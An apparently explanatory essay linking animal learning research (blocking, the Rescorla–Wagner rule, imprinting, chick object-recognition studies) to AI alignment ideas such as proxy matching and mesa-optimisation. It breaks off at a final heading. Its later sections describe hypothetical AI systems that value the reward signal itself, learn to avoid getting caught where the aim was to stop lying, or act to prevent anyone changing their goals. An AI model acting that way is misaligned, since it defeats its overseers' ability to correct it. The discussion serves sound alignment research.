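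One group of rats had 16 trials in which a noise came before the shock, then eight trials with the noise and a light together. Another group had only the eight combined trials. When Kamin turned on the light alone, the second group almost stopped pressing, with a ratio of about 0.05, but the first group kept pressing almost as usual, at about 0.45. Both groups had seen the light before a shock equally often. Kamin called the effect blocking, because learning about the noise first had prevented the rats from learning about the light. If he made the shock stronger when he introduced the light, the rats did learn about the light. He concluded that animals learn about a cue when the outcome surprises them.

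Some psychologists doubt that blocking is as dependable as textbooks suggest. Maes and colleagues reported 15 failures to reproduce it. In *Strawman argument characterises critique of Kamin blocking effect*, Seraganian (2022) replies that they may have used unsuitable cues, tested the animals too many times and relied on a single type of control group. Maes and colleagues maintain that their failures are meaningful and that researchers need to establish the conditions under which blocking occurs. Even if Seraganian is right, blocking depends on details that a simple description of the experiment leaves out.

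### The Rescorla–Wagner rule

In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned Kamin's idea about surprise into a formula. Each cue has a strength, *V*, meaning how much it contributes to the animal's expectation of the outcome. After every trial, the strength of each cue that was present changes by

Δ*V* = *α* × *β* × (*λ* − Σ*V*).

*α* is the salience of the cue, or how noticeable it is, and *β* is a learning rate. *λ* is the size of the outcome, which is zero if nothing happens, and Σ*V* is the sum of the strengths of all the cues present. The difference in brackets is the prediction error. According to *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map*, the crucial step was to calculate this error once from all the cues together, rather than separately for each cue as in an earlier equation.

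Suppose two cues always appear together, one with a salience of 0.5 and the other with a salience of 0.1. The outcome and the learning rate are both 1, and both cues' strengths start at zero. On the first trial the error is 1, so the strengths rise to 0.5 and 0.1. Their sum is 0.6, which leaves an error of 0.4, and after the second trial they are 0.7 and 0.14. The error keeps shrinking until the strengths settle at about 0.83 and 0.17, in proportion to the saliences. If the more salient cue is then removed, the animal's expectation is only 0.17, even though the outcome followed the other cue on every trial. If the animal had learned from the less salient cue alone, its strength would have kept rising towards 1.

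The formula explains blocking in the same way. If one cue already has a strength of 1 when a second appears, the prediction error is zero and the second cue gains no strength.

Any two strengths that add up to 1 predict every combined trial perfectly, so those trials cannot distinguish between such combinations. Which one the animal learns depends on salience and the order of training. The trainer can separate the cues by alternating trials in which the strong cue appears alone without a reward and trials in which both cues appear with one. Only strengths of 0 for the strong cue and 1 for the weak cue fit both kinds of trial. According to the formula, however, the weak cue needs about 33 such pairs of trials to reach a strength of 0.9, whereas the original training came within about 1% of its final result in five trials.

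### The same rule in a machine

Machine-learning researchers train most of their systems by gradient descent. They measure a system's error, work out how a small change in each of its adjustable numbers would affect it, and move each number slightly in the direction that reduces the error. For one simple kind of system, this procedure is exactly the Rescorla–Wagner rule.

The system is a linear predictor, which multiplies each input *x* by a weight *w* and adds up the results. Its squared error on one trial, halved for convenience, is

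*E* = ½(*λ* − Σ*wx*)².

The slope of *E* with respect to one weight is −(*λ* − Σ*wx*)*x*. Gradient descent moves the weight against the slope, so

Δ*w* = *β*(*λ* − Σ*wx*)*x*.

If *x* is 1 for a cue that is present and 0 for one that is absent, this is the animal rule with equal saliences. Saliences can differ if each cue that is present has an input of √*α* instead of 1. Its contribution to the prediction is then *V* = √*α* × *w*, and one step of gradient descent changes that contribution by *αβ*(*λ* − Σ*V*), as Rescorla and Wagner proposed. A salient cue for an animal therefore corresponds to a large input for a machine. The engineers Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff had published essentially the same method in 1960, for training simple electronic circuits.

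The formula accounts for blocking and overshadowing, and it also implies that a reward can weaken a cue. If an animal learns two cues separately until each has a strength of 1, then together they predict an outcome of 2. A single reward, worth 1, falls short of that prediction, so both strengths should drop. *A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning* describes an experiment by Rescorla in which animals responded less to each cue after he had rewarded the two together. Psychologists call this effect overexpectation.

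The equivalence also implies that if two cues disagree often enough to make one set of strengths better than all others, a linear predictor with a small learning rate will eventually get close to that set. Salience affects only how long this takes. This fits the finding by Hermann and colleagues that linear models, unlike deep networks, were relatively free of the bias towards easily extracted features.

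### Where the comparison breaks down

The Rescorla–Wagner rule treats salience as fixed, but an animal's experience can change how readily it learns about a cue. If an experimenter repeatedly sounds a tone and nothing happens, the animal later takes longer to learn that the tone signals food, an effect called latent inhibition. Under the rule, those early trials should have no effect, because the animal expects nothing and gets nothing, so the prediction error is zero.

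Other theories explain such results by changes in attention. Pearce and Hall (1980) describe two families of theory, one in which an expected outcome produces less learning and another in which the cue loses effectiveness. If rats or rabbits fail to learn about a second cue because they have stopped attending to it, they should also be slow to learn about it later, when it appears on its own. But rabbits that had learned to blink at a tone later learned about the previously blocked light as quickly as rabbits that had never seen it, which supports the error-based explanation for that task.

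The formula sometimes ranks cues in the wrong order. *The fate of redundant cues* reports experiments with a blocked cue and an uninformative cue. The blocked cue always appeared with another cue that predicted the outcome by itself, while the uninformative cue appeared equally often with and without the outcome. If the cues are equally salient, the formula gives the blocked cue a final strength of zero and the uninformative cue about 0.33, but the animals responded more strongly to the blocked cue.

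A linear rule also cannot learn every combination of cues. An animal can learn that a light or a tone alone means food but both together mean none. A linear rule adds the strengths of the two cues, so it cannot fit this pattern unless the combination counts as a third cue. A network with several layers can build that third cue itself, and researchers train it by gradient descent on an error, just as they would a linear predictor. But the earlier layers are learning too, so the inputs to the final layer change during training. How much a weight changes depends on the weights in other layers, so a feature the network has begun to use can gain strength faster than one it has barely used. The simple division of 0.83 to 0.17 therefore no longer holds, and deep networks can show a much stronger preference for simple features.

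### Pigeons that preferred a new colour

A learned preference can also go beyond anything that earned a reward. In 1959 Hanson published an experiment in which pigeons learned to peck at a disc when it was lit with green light of 550 nanometres. Some of them also saw an unrewarded light of 555, 560, 570 or 590 nanometres. Hanson then showed the pigeons a range of colours without giving any food.

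Birds that had seen only the rewarded light pecked most at 550 nanometres. Birds that had also learned to distinguish it from an unrewarded light of similar wavelength pecked most at about 540, a colour they had not seen in training. This shift away from the unrewarded light, which psychologists call peak shift, tended to be larger when that light was closer to 550.

Kenneth Spence had proposed an explanation for such effects in 1937. Reward raises the response to the rewarded stimulus and, to a lesser degree, to similar ones. Lack of reward lowers the response to the other stimulus and those similar to it in the same way. The following invented numbers show the result of subtracting the decrease from the increase.

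| Wavelength (nanometres) | 530 | 540 | 550 | 560 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from reward at 550 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| Loss from no reward at 560 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Net response | 5 | 7 | 6 | 4 |

The highest net response is at 540, because the unrewarded light reduces the response there less than at 550. This explanation is incomplete, because subtraction should make the new peak lower than the original, but Hanson's pigeons pecked more at their new preferred colour than birds trained without the second light pecked at 550.

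During training, a bird that preferred exactly 550 would have earned the same food as one that preferred light further from 560. The test at 540 distinguished the two preferences. The shift resembles the response to supernormal stimuli, except that the pigeons learned their exaggerated preference rather than inheriting it.

### Dogs that may follow their handlers

Trainers of detection dogs still have to guard against unintended cues. The editorial *Working Dogs* describes how Guest and colleagues investigated a sudden drop in the performance of dogs trained to detect disease in urine. They found that some samples had touched a testing dipstick and others had not, and that this difference had helped the dogs early in training.

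A dog can also learn the intended smell too narrowly. *Canine Olfaction* reports that among dogs trained to detect potassium chlorate, an ingredient of some explosives, 87% missed at least one of four mixtures that contained it. Training with mixtures tends to help.

The handler is a harder cue to remove, because the dog always works with a handler, who has to interpret its behaviour. *Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search Behavior* warns that a handler who unintentionally prompts an alert may cause an improper search for drugs. In *Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes* (2011), Lisa Lit, Julie Schweitzer and Anita Oberbauer tested the influence of handlers' beliefs. They recruited 18 teams of one handler and one dog trained to find drugs, explosives or both. Each team searched four areas twice, for a total of 144 searches. The researchers told the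 handlers that in two of the areas, a piece of paper marked the location of a target scent. None of the areas contained drugs or explosives, so every alert was false.

One area had only a paper marker, another had hidden food and toys to attract the dog, a third had both in the same place, and the fourth had neither. Handlers reported 225 alerts, and only 21 of the 144 searches had no alerts. The average number of alerts did not differ between the four conditions, but the locations of the alerts did. In areas with markers, handlers reported more alerts at the marked place than elsewhere, and the paper influenced where they reported alerts more than the food and toys did.

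Critics, including people who train police dogs, object that the researchers recorded what handlers reported. A handler who expected to find something may have prompted the dog to alert, as von Osten prompted Hans, or may have mistaken ordinary sniffing for an alert, in which case the dog made no error. Critics also point out that the researchers misled the handlers about the scents, which may have put unusual pressure on them to find something, and that the experiment included no real targets, so it could not measure how often the dogs would have been right. Another reason for caution is that the total number of alerts did not differ between conditions, so the markers seem to have changed where handlers reported alerts more than how many they reported.

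Handlers interviewed for *Insights from the field* see detection as teamwork and say that a dog may work less well with someone else. This could be because the usual handler is skilled at reading that dog's subtle behaviour, or because the dog has learned to follow cues. Lazarowski, Krichbaum and colleagues (2020) stress in *Methodological Considerations in Canine Olfactory Detection Research* that test design and experimental controls are important in measuring what dogs can do. To tell whether the dog was prompted or the handler was mistaken, researchers could hide real scents in some of the areas, film every search, and ask people who do not know where the scents or markers are to judge the alerts from the dog's behaviour alone.

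## How newly hatched chicks learn who their mother is

A newly hatched chick learns to recognise its mother simply by seeing her, without any reward like the bread and carrots Hans received. Biologists call this filial imprinting. Chicks, ducklings and goslings can walk soon after hatching, and one that strays from its family is likely to die, so it has to learn quickly which animal to follow. The young bird approaches a conspicuous moving object it sees early in life, stays near it and learns what it looks like. In nature, that object is almost always the mother.

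*Functional MRI of imprinting memory in awake newborn domestic chicks* credits the first description of imprinting to Douglas Spalding, a nineteenth-century naturalist, but the Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz made it famous in the 1930s. Lorenz divided a clutch of greylag goose eggs, leaving some with the goose and hatching the others in an incubator. The incubator goslings saw him first and followed him. When he put all the goslings under a box and lifted it, those that had hatched under the goose ran to her and the rest ran to him.

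The target for a gosling to follow is its mother, and the proxy is a conspicuous thing that moves nearby in its first days. Hatching in an incubator is the distribution shift that separates the two. Lorenz's incubator-hatched goslings followed him as capably as those hatched by the goose followed her, so this was not a capability failure. It looks more like a wrong goal than a false belief, since nothing suggests that a gosling has a general idea of a mother and mistakes a man for one.

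### A red box in place of a hen

Lorenz believed that imprinting could happen only in a short period after hatching and could not be undone, and *Parental behavior and newborn attachment in birds* still describes it as irreversible. McCabe's *Filial Imprinting* (2026) gives a more qualified account, based on decades of experiments with domestic chicks. The sensitive period falls in the first few days after hatching and depends on thyroid hormones, though extra hormone cannot extend it beyond about ten days.

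In a typical experiment, researchers show a chick either a rotating red box lit from inside or a rotating blue cylinder, and later let it choose between the two. The chick's preference score is the percentage of its approach that it directs at the familiar object, so 50 means no preference. Fifteen minutes of exposure produces a preference that lasts at least two days, and an hour produces about the same score. If the chicks then spend part of the next day with the other object, their preference for the first one weakens, but less so after the longer exposure. Living with other chicks also weakens an attachment to a box or cylinder. A mistaken attachment is therefore partly reversible, at least early on.

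A chick has to learn what its mother looks like from many angles. After brief exposure to an object, chicks go through a phase of preferring things that look slightly different from it, which may lead them to look at the object from new sides. They also seem to group together whatever they see in quick succession. In one experiment, researchers showed chicks two views of a model hen, switching between them quickly for some chicks and slowly for others. The researchers then rewarded the chicks with gentle heat for approaching one of the views. Chicks that had seen the views alternate quickly took longer to learn to tell them apart, probably because they had already combined them into one object.

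### An inborn preference and a separate memory

In the 1980s Gabriel Horn, Mark Johnson and Johan Bolhuis argued that imprinting depends on two separate processes. An inborn preference directs the chick's attention to things that look roughly like a hen, and a learning system then builds a detailed representation of whatever the chick attends to.

Horn's group located the learning system by measuring RNA production in the brain as chicks imprinted. It rose in a small part of the forebrain now called the intermediate and medial mesopallium, or IMM, and the increase depended on how much a chick had learned. Chicks that lost the IMM on both sides before training did not imprint, though the researchers detected no other change in their behaviour. In another experiment, researchers stimulated the IMM with electrical pulses at either 1.5 or 4.5 per second for five hours in total. When the chicks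 later saw lights flashing at these two rates, they approached the one that matched the pulses they had received. Stimulating two visual areas of the forebrain had no such effect. This is strong evidence that the IMM stores what a chick has imprinted on, because the researchers had in effect created the memory by stimulating it.

The evidence for an inborn preference comes mainly from tests with stuffed jungle fowl, the wild relatives of domestic chickens. Chicks that have never seen a hen tend to prefer a stuffed fowl to a box. They need some mild stimulation to develop this preference, but they do not need to see anything in particular. The preference does not appear in chicks left undisturbed in a dark incubator, but taking them out and putting them in a running wheel is enough to produce it.

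Horn and McCabe found in 1984 that removing the IMM impaired the preferences of chicks trained on a red box much more than those of chicks trained on a stuffed fowl. Chicks without an IMM could still be drawn to a fowl, but they could not learn to recognise a particular one. After four 50-minute sessions with a stuffed fowl, normal chicks choose it over another that looks much like it, and McCabe reports that chicks whose IMM was removed before training cannot do this. A nerve poison that impairs imprinting also leaves the inborn preference intact. The inborn preference and imprinting therefore depend on different mechanisms, even though in a farmyard both lead the chick to the same bird.

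The inborn preference is imprecise. It responds mainly to the head and neck, and chicks that have it will also approach a stuffed duck or a stuffed polecat, a predator. It also varies with ancestry. *Newborn chicks show inherited variability in early social predispositions for hen-like stimuli* compared chicks of three breeds that could approach either a stuffed hen or a scrambled version of it. As a group, the chicks preferred the intact hen in the first five minutes, but the breeds differed over the whole test.

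Chicks have other inborn biases, including preferences for red, which is prominent on a hen's head, and for things that start moving by themselves. Queen Mary University of London's *Unsupervised strategies for naive animals* describes a 2026 model by Elisabetta Versace and Benjamin de Bivort in which several weak biases together reduce false alarms. For example, if a swaying branch set off each of two detectors a fifth of the time, independently, it would set off both only once in 25 times. The benefit is smaller if the same object tends to set off both detectors, as a stuffed polecat might well do.

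The inborn preference can also help correct an early mistake. Johnson, Bolhuis and Horn reported in 1985 that the preferences of chicks trained on a red box shifted toward a stuffed fowl during the next day, as the inborn preference developed. Johnson and John Morton later proposed a similar two-part account of how human babies learn faces. They called the inborn attraction to face-like patterns "Conspec" and the learning that follows "Conlern".

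### Chicks raised with a single object

A farmyard chick sees thousands of things before anyone can test it, so it is hard to tell how much of its skill at recognising objects comes from experience. Justin Wood, a psychologist now at Indiana University, therefore raised chicks in chambers where he controlled every object they saw. In *Newborn chickens generate invariant object representations* (2013), he tested whether a chick that had seen one object from a narrow range of angles could recognise it from others.

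*Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Pandey, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes the design and uses data from 35 of the chicks. The chicks hatched in darkness and lived alone in chambers with screens on two walls. For the first week, the only object they saw was a virtual one, which turned back and forth through 60 degrees every six seconds and switched screens every two hours. In the second week, for 20 minutes of every hour, the chamber showed the familiar object on one screen and a new object on the other, and recorded where the chick spent its time. A trial counted as correct if the chick spent more time with the familiar object. The tests covered 12 ranges of viewpoint, 11 of them new, and each chick completed hundreds of trials.

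The chicks recognised their object from the new viewpoints as well as from the familiar one. On some trials, the familiar object seen from a new angle differed more from the training video, pixel by pixel, than the unfamiliar object did. A chick that had only stored a picture would have tended to choose the wrong screen on those trials. The chicks did well on them, which suggests that they recognised the object rather than remembering an image of it.

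Later experiments found that chicks can manage with very little. Wood and Wood (2015), in *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition*, gave them just three images of an object, taken 15 degrees apart, and they could still recognise it from other angles. But some kinds of unnatural experience prevent normal learning:

- If the object turns too fast, the chick's representation becomes distorted in the direction of the motion, and the chick no longer recognises the object reliably from new viewpoints.
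- If the object moves jerkily, chicks fail even simple tests of colour and shape. *A smoothness constraint on the development of object recognition* reports impaired recognition in chicks raised this way.
- If the object is a line drawing with no surfaces, chicks do not learn to recognise it. They remained at chance after more than 100 hours of exposure in *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features of Objects*.

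The evidence on speed is partly disputed. An earlier study found that chicks with equal experience of slow and fast objects preferred the slow ones, which seemed to support the idea that slow motion helps them learn. Lemaire (2020), in *No evidence of spontaneous preference for slowly moving objects*, could not reproduce this preference. He found no preference with a rotating blue cube, and a strong preference for the faster object with shapes like those in the original study. Chicks may be drawn to fast objects and still learn better from slow ones, so his results are stronger evidence against the preference than against the recognition tests.

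Some of a chick's expectations about objects survive abnormal experience. Wood and others raised chicks in a virtual world where objects disappeared behind one screen and came out from behind another, without crossing the gap. When tested, these chicks still searched where an object had gone out of sight. They behaved no differently from chicks raised with natural motion, a finding that the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes discusses in his post *Woods’ new preprint on object permanence*. A week of contrary evidence did not stop the chicks from expecting an object to be where it disappeared, but a week of equally artificial experience can prevent a chick from learning what an object looks like.

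### Neural networks trained on a chick's views

Machine-learning systems usually train on thousands or millions of different pictures, so a chick that learns from one object seems far more efficient. Wood's group suspected that this comparison was unfair, because a moving chick sees its one object from a huge number of positions. Pandey and colleagues built copies of the chambers in a video-game engine, moved a simulated chick through them and recorded images of what it would see. They then trained neural networks on 10,000 unlabelled images from each rearing condition.

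Networks trained with five different methods told the two objects apart from new viewpoints 68.5% to 82.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. To get these scores, the researchers added a simple classifier to each trained network and trained it on labelled pictures of both objects from 11 of the 12 viewpoint ranges. The chicks had no such help, so their task was not quite the same. The networks did worse, but still better than chance, when the classifier was trained on only one range.

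Some networks also had part of this ability before training. A 34-layer convolutional network, whose design treats nearby pixels as related, scored 76.1% untrained, with random settings. A ten-layer one scored 60.1% untrained and 88.9% after training. To reduce this built-in advantage, the researchers made a four-layer network that scored 52.5% untrained, almost at chance. They trained it to give similar representations to images that appeared within about 300 milliseconds of each other, and its score rose to 77.2%. This method groups views that occur close together in time, much as the chicks seemed to group the two views of the model hen. Most networks trained this way also did well and badly on the same viewpoints as the chicks.

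Shared failures are more informative than shared successes, because many different methods can succeed at an easy task. *Common Visual Learning Constraints in Transformers and Newborn Brains* (Pandey et al., 2024) repeated the line-drawing test with two kinds of network that learned from timing. Transformers, which lack the built-in assumptions of convolutional networks, failed with line drawings, as the chicks had. Convolutional networks learned from both line drawings and ordinary objects, so whether a network matched the chicks depended on its built-in assumptions as well as its experience.

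Pandey, Wood and Wood (2025), in *Computational origins of shape perception*, asked whether such experience also teaches a network to group new objects by shape. Their untrained transformers grouped objects by colour. After training on 80,000 simulated chick's-eye images of one rotating object, the transformers grouped new objects by shape if the simulated chick had looked and moved around freely. They did not develop this preference for shape when the researchers restricted the chick's movements so that it saw fewer different views.

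The training method gave the networks some help. During training, the researchers changed the images' colours in 80% of cases and removed colour in 20%. This made colour an unreliable way to tell that two images belong together, so training favoured the use of shape. Pandey and colleagues separately found that a simulated retina, with its uneven distribution of light-sensitive cells, could provide enough natural variation to replace these alterations.

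Some of what looks inborn in a chick may also come from learning before it hatches. Waves of spontaneous activity sweep across the retina while the chick is in the egg, before there is anything to see. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026), in *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, trained transformers on up to 160,000 images of such waves, simulated with settings for chicks. Early layers became sensitive to edges and later layers to shape, and each later layer drew on a larger part of the image. The researchers conclude that brains and transformers learn in common ways. The evidence is indirect, because they compared the networks with general features of animal visual systems rather than with recordings from newly hatched chicks. A well-organised visual system also does not explain why a chick would want to approach a head and neck.

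*A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation Across Animals and Machines* reports a harder test, in which real and simulated chicks were raised with one object and then shown it against new backgrounds. All the real chicks recognised the object, but none of the simulated ones did, whichever learning algorithm controlled them. The networks had learned representations that included the background, which was as good a sign of the object as its shape in the chamber where the chicks grew up.

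### Imprinting as a model for giving AI its goals

The mayfly follows a fixed cue for its whole adult life, whereas a chick's crude preference determines what the chick learns about. Genes could not specify a particular hen's face in advance, but they can make a chick look at something hen-like for long enough to learn that face. The learned representation then guides the chick far more precisely than the original cue could, so the chick can tell its mother from a neighbouring hen. This depends on a normal early environment, in which the mother is nearby and the chick sees her move in ways it can learn from.

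Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, sees imprinting as a way to produce intended goals, whereas writers on AI risk often treat human evolution as a warning that training can produce unintended ones. He calls the mechanism *proxy matching*. An older part of the brain contains a simple detector for mothers, while a newer part learns a model of the world from experience. The mother is prominent in that experience, so the model comes to represent her well. The detector and this learned representation tend to be active at the same time, so the brain can use the detector to find the representation and connect it to the urge to follow. The representation then replaces the detector in controlling that urge.

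For an AI, the designers would write a rough detector for something they care about but cannot define exactly. They would let the system learn about the world, then find the internal representation that best matches the detector. The system's goal would be whatever that representation stands for. The designers would not have to define a person's wellbeing, for example, if their detector were good enough to pick out the concept the system had already learned.

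*The technical alignment problem*, which Steven Byrnes last revised in January 2026, sets out a broader theory for hypothetical AI systems that work like brains. Byrnes divides such a system into a "Steering Subsystem", which the programmers write, and learned parts that include a model of the world. In an animal, the Steering Subsystem contains innate drives, such as the one that makes pain bad. A learned value function predicts how the drives will respond to an imagined plan, and the system pursues plans with a high predicted value. When a prediction is wrong, the value function changes to reduce the error, using a method related to the Rescorla–Wagner rule. Over time, concepts in the world model acquire value because the system learns to associate them with the drives.

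In a gosling, the steering part would contain the crude attraction to moving, goose-like things, and the learned value would attach to the representation of one goose. The important difference from Cannell's scheme is that Byrnes's value function keeps changing for as long as the system learns, whereas proxy matching attaches a goal to a learned concept, which then replaces the detector.

### How a crude signal can select the wrong concept

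Both schemes can fail because a crude signal usually fits more than one concept. Suppose a gosling's detector responds to any large moving thing with a head and neck. Over 1,000 moments of the gosling's early life, its mother is in view for 300. The detector responds in 280 of those, and in 14 of the other 700, when some other animal walks past. The concept "my mother" agrees with the detector 280 + 686 = 966 times out of 1,000, or 96.6% of the time, but the concept "large moving thing with a head and neck" agrees with it every time. If the brain chose the learned concept that fitted best, it would choose this proxy. If Lorenz had been in view instead of the goose, the concept of Lorenz would also have scored 96.6%, so the brain could not have detected the mistake from the score.

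A gosling probably avoids the first mistake because it has few concepts to choose from and is learning how one particular object looks. An advanced AI would have many more concepts, and might well have one of the detector itself. Byrnes makes the same point about rewards. Any training history is perfectly consistent with a system that values the reward signal for its own sake. Similarly, penalties for lying could equally well produce a dislike of getting caught or a dislike of lying.

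He gives other reasons why a system could come to value the wrong thing. It can misjudge what caused a reward, as a person might become nervous around the twin of someone who had hit them. A concept can also change after the system has come to value it. An AI that aims to do what a person wants may at first assume that the person's wishes are consistent. If it later learns that people have conflicting wishes, it is unclear what its goal refers to.

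Timing is also a problem. Early in training, the world model has no concepts to select, so a match made then may attach to something primitive. Later, a capable system whose goals are already wrong may act to prevent anyone from changing them. Byrnes describes this as a handover between two stages. At first the system is too incompetent to interfere with its training, and by the second stage, designers hope, it has come to approve of that training. He writes that nobody has a solution.

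The chick's task is also easier than the designers' would be. Its mother is a visible object that moves as one piece, and selection has tested the inborn preference on a vast number of hatchlings. A person's wellbeing has no visible features, such as a head and neck, for a detector to pick out. Even with a visible target, the system may not have learned the right concept. The simulated chicks that could not separate an object from its background had no representation of the object alone, so even a perfectly accurate detector would have attached their goal to the object together with the wall behind it.

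Designers could use several crude signals, as chicks do, and keep them active after the first match. A later signal can partly undo an early mistake, as it did in the chicks that imprinted on a red box and then moved towards a stuffed fowl. This worked because the later preference was a better guide to hens than whatever first drew the chicks to the box. A second signal that favoured the same wrong concept would have strengthened their attachment to the box.

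## Human appetites and the comparison of evolution with AI training

Human babies, like chicks, are born with preferences that shape what they learn to want. A newborn's face relaxes at sugar water and screws up at something bitter. Writers on AI risk often cite this liking for sweetness, and the use of contraception, as evidence that a process can select strongly for one thing and produce creatures that want another. The biology is more complicated than their examples suggest, and critics dispute nearly every step of the argument.

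### Sweetness, sugar and modern food

In most wild foods sweetness comes from sugar, which the body burns as fuel, and fruit gets sweeter as it ripens. Eating sweet things would therefore have helped ancestors who often went short of food. Other species provide good evidence that selection preserves the sense of sweetness where it is useful. Cats, which live almost entirely on meat, have a broken copy of a gene for the sweet receptor and show no interest in sugar. Sea lions and several other meat-eating mammals have lost the same gene through different mutations. Hummingbirds, which descend from birds with no working sweet receptor, evolved a new sugar detector from a receptor for savoury tastes.

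A taste for sweetness helped our ancestors because sweetness indicated energy and energy was scarce. With modern food, both conditions hold less often. Sucralose, an artificial sweetener, is about 600 times as sweet as table sugar and supplies almost no energy. Refined sugar still supplies energy, but many people who eat it already have more than they need.

Biologists speak of an evolutionary mismatch when a trait that was useful in an earlier environment does harm in a new one, as in the traps that catch mayflies and turtle hatchlings. There is good experimental evidence that modern food can make people overeat. In a trial published in 2019 by Kevin Hall and colleagues, 20 adults lived in a clinic and could eat as much as they liked, with ultra-processed meals for two weeks and unprocessed meals for another two. On the ultra-processed diet they ate about 500 more kilocalories a day and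 gained about 0.9 kilograms. But the researchers matched the sugar content of the two menus, so a taste for sweetness cannot be the whole explanation.

The evidence is weaker that a particular ancient adaptation is responsible. In 1962 the geneticist James Neel proposed that famines had favoured "thrifty" genes for storing fat. Later searches found little evidence that selection favoured most of the gene variants that raise body weight today, though a variant common in Samoa may be an exception. There is also evidence against the idea that people gain weight because they no longer move like hunter-gatherers. Herman Pontzer and colleagues reported in 2012 that the Hadza, who hunt and gather in Tanzania, use about as much energy a day as Westerners of the same size.

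Even a clear mismatch in diet would not show that people are failing by evolution's measure, which is reproduction, because much of the harm from a poor diet comes after people have had their children.

### Sex without children

Contraception affects reproduction more directly. Sexual desire led to children often enough that selection did not have to produce a separate desire for each pregnancy. Couples who use contraception can satisfy their sexual desire without having children. Since the 1960s, when the contraceptive pill became available, the average number of children per woman worldwide has fallen from about five to a little over two.

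The pill did not cause all of that fall, since parents also have fewer children when more of them survive and when raising them costs more. French birth rates began to drop in the eighteenth century, long before modern contraceptives. Kaj Sotala's essay *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023) calls it misleading to say that evolution made humans care about sex and that contraception only recently broke the link between sex and offspring. People in many earlier societies limited their families by abstinence, long breastfeeding, abortion or infanticide. Many people also want children for their own sake and work hard to raise them, so sexual desire was never the only motive for reproducing.

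Natural selection is still acting on humans. If the desire for children is partly heritable, people who want more children will tend to leave more descendants, so low birth rates may be a temporary response to a new environment.

### The argument from evolution to AI

Biologists measure reproductive success by inclusive genetic fitness, which counts the copies of its genes that an individual passes on and those it helps its relatives pass on. The argument about AI then runs as follows:

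1. Natural selection favoured genes that led to more copies of themselves.
2. It produced people who want food, sex, friends, status and children, and who rarely try to maximise copies of their genes, even when they understand genetics.
3. Training an AI resembles natural selection, because it keeps whatever scores well without specifying what the resulting system wants.
4. Training an AI on an objective therefore need not produce an AI that pursues that objective.

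Many writers also hold that it probably will not, which is a much stronger claim.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gave the argument a technical vocabulary. Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Gradient descent is an optimiser because it searches for network settings that reduce error. If the network it finds is also an optimiser, they call that network a *mesa-optimiser*, from a Greek word they give as the opposite of "meta". The mesa-optimiser's objective, called the mesa-objective, may differ from the base objective of the training process. In the comparison with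 evolution, natural selection is the base optimiser and human brains are mesa-optimisers.

Their formal statement has two levels. Let *B* be the base objective, *M* the mesa-objective, *θ* the network's settings and *π* its policy, meaning what it does in each situation. Training looks for the *θ* that maximises

E[*B*(*π*)], where *π* is the policy that maximises E[*M*(*π* | *θ*)].

E stands for the average over the situations in training. The base objective scores only the policy, not *M* itself, so any mesa-objective that leads to the same behaviour in training gets the same score. For example, an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red might learn to seek red things, as the forager did.

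A second example shows that a system can have enough information to identify the right objective and still learn the wrong one. In it, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the agent earns a reward when the lamp lights. The agent can tell from the delay that the reward depends on the lamp, but an agent that wants to press buttons behaves exactly like one that wants light, so training cannot favour either.

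Hubinger and colleagues also describe a system that behaves well only because it is mistaken. A cleaning robot wants as little stuff to exist as possible and falsely believes that cleaning destroys dirt, so it cleans diligently until it learns that this is false. Here a better world model makes the behaviour worse, whereas the forager picks better once it understands which berries are poisonous.

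Mesa-optimisation is narrower than goal misgeneralisation as Shah and colleagues define it, because it requires an internal search. An agent trained on red doors might have learned to turn towards red without any search. Hubinger and colleagues say that the conditions under which training produces mesa-optimisers are poorly understood. They offer evolution only as "an evocative analogy (and, to some extent, an existence proof)", and do not expect the analogy to survive close scrutiny.

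### When a proxy makes a better reward

A creature that wanted only to spread its genes might have spread fewer of them, so the second premise doesn't necessarily describe a flaw in evolution. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a child with that single goal. To learn not to stub its toe, the child would have to work out that an injury slightly lowers its chance of having children twenty years later. A child who feels pain learns to avoid the injury immediately. The child with the single goal would also need an inborn idea of genes, because early humans could not see or hear anything that revealed genes existed.

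Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis, Andrew Barto and Jonathan Sorg made this idea precise in 2010, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. They separated the measure by which a designer judges an agent, which they called fitness, from the reward the agent learns from. The best reward is the one that leads to the highest average fitness:

*r*\* = the reward *r* that maximises E[*F*(*h*)].

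*F* is fitness, and *h* is the agent's whole history as it learns from *r* in one of the environments it might face. The formula does not require *r* to equal *F*. An agent with perfect knowledge and unlimited ability to plan would lose nothing by using fitness as its reward, but an agent with a short life or limited understanding may do better with a different reward. In their simulations of agents searching for food, the best rewards could include a bonus for steps that led towards food but had no fitness value in themselves.

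An invented example shows why. Suppose an animal makes 1,000 choices between two foods, only one of which is nourishing, and the sweeter food is the nourishing one 900 times. An animal whose only reward is the birth of offspring gets a signal a few times in its life, after hundreds of meals, so it learns almost nothing about food. It chooses at random and eats about 500 nourishing meals. Another animal enjoys sweetness and needs about 20 tries to learn which foods are sweet. It gets about 10 of those right and then 90% of the other 980, for a total of about 890. The proxy reward leads to about 390 more nourishing meals, even though it favors the wrong food one time in ten.

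If the environment changes so that the sweeter food is nourishing only 30% of the time, the animal that likes sweetness eats about 300 nourishing meals, fewer than the animal that chooses at random. The animal that likes sweetness has not changed, but its proxy no longer suits the environment.

So a difference between the measure and the reward isn't evidence that a designer made a mistake. People who train AI systems also have reason to use proxies, since the outcomes they care about may be slow or expensive to measure. Anyone who copies evolution's method for its efficiency also gets its vulnerability to changing conditions.

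### From helpful behaviour to a changed world

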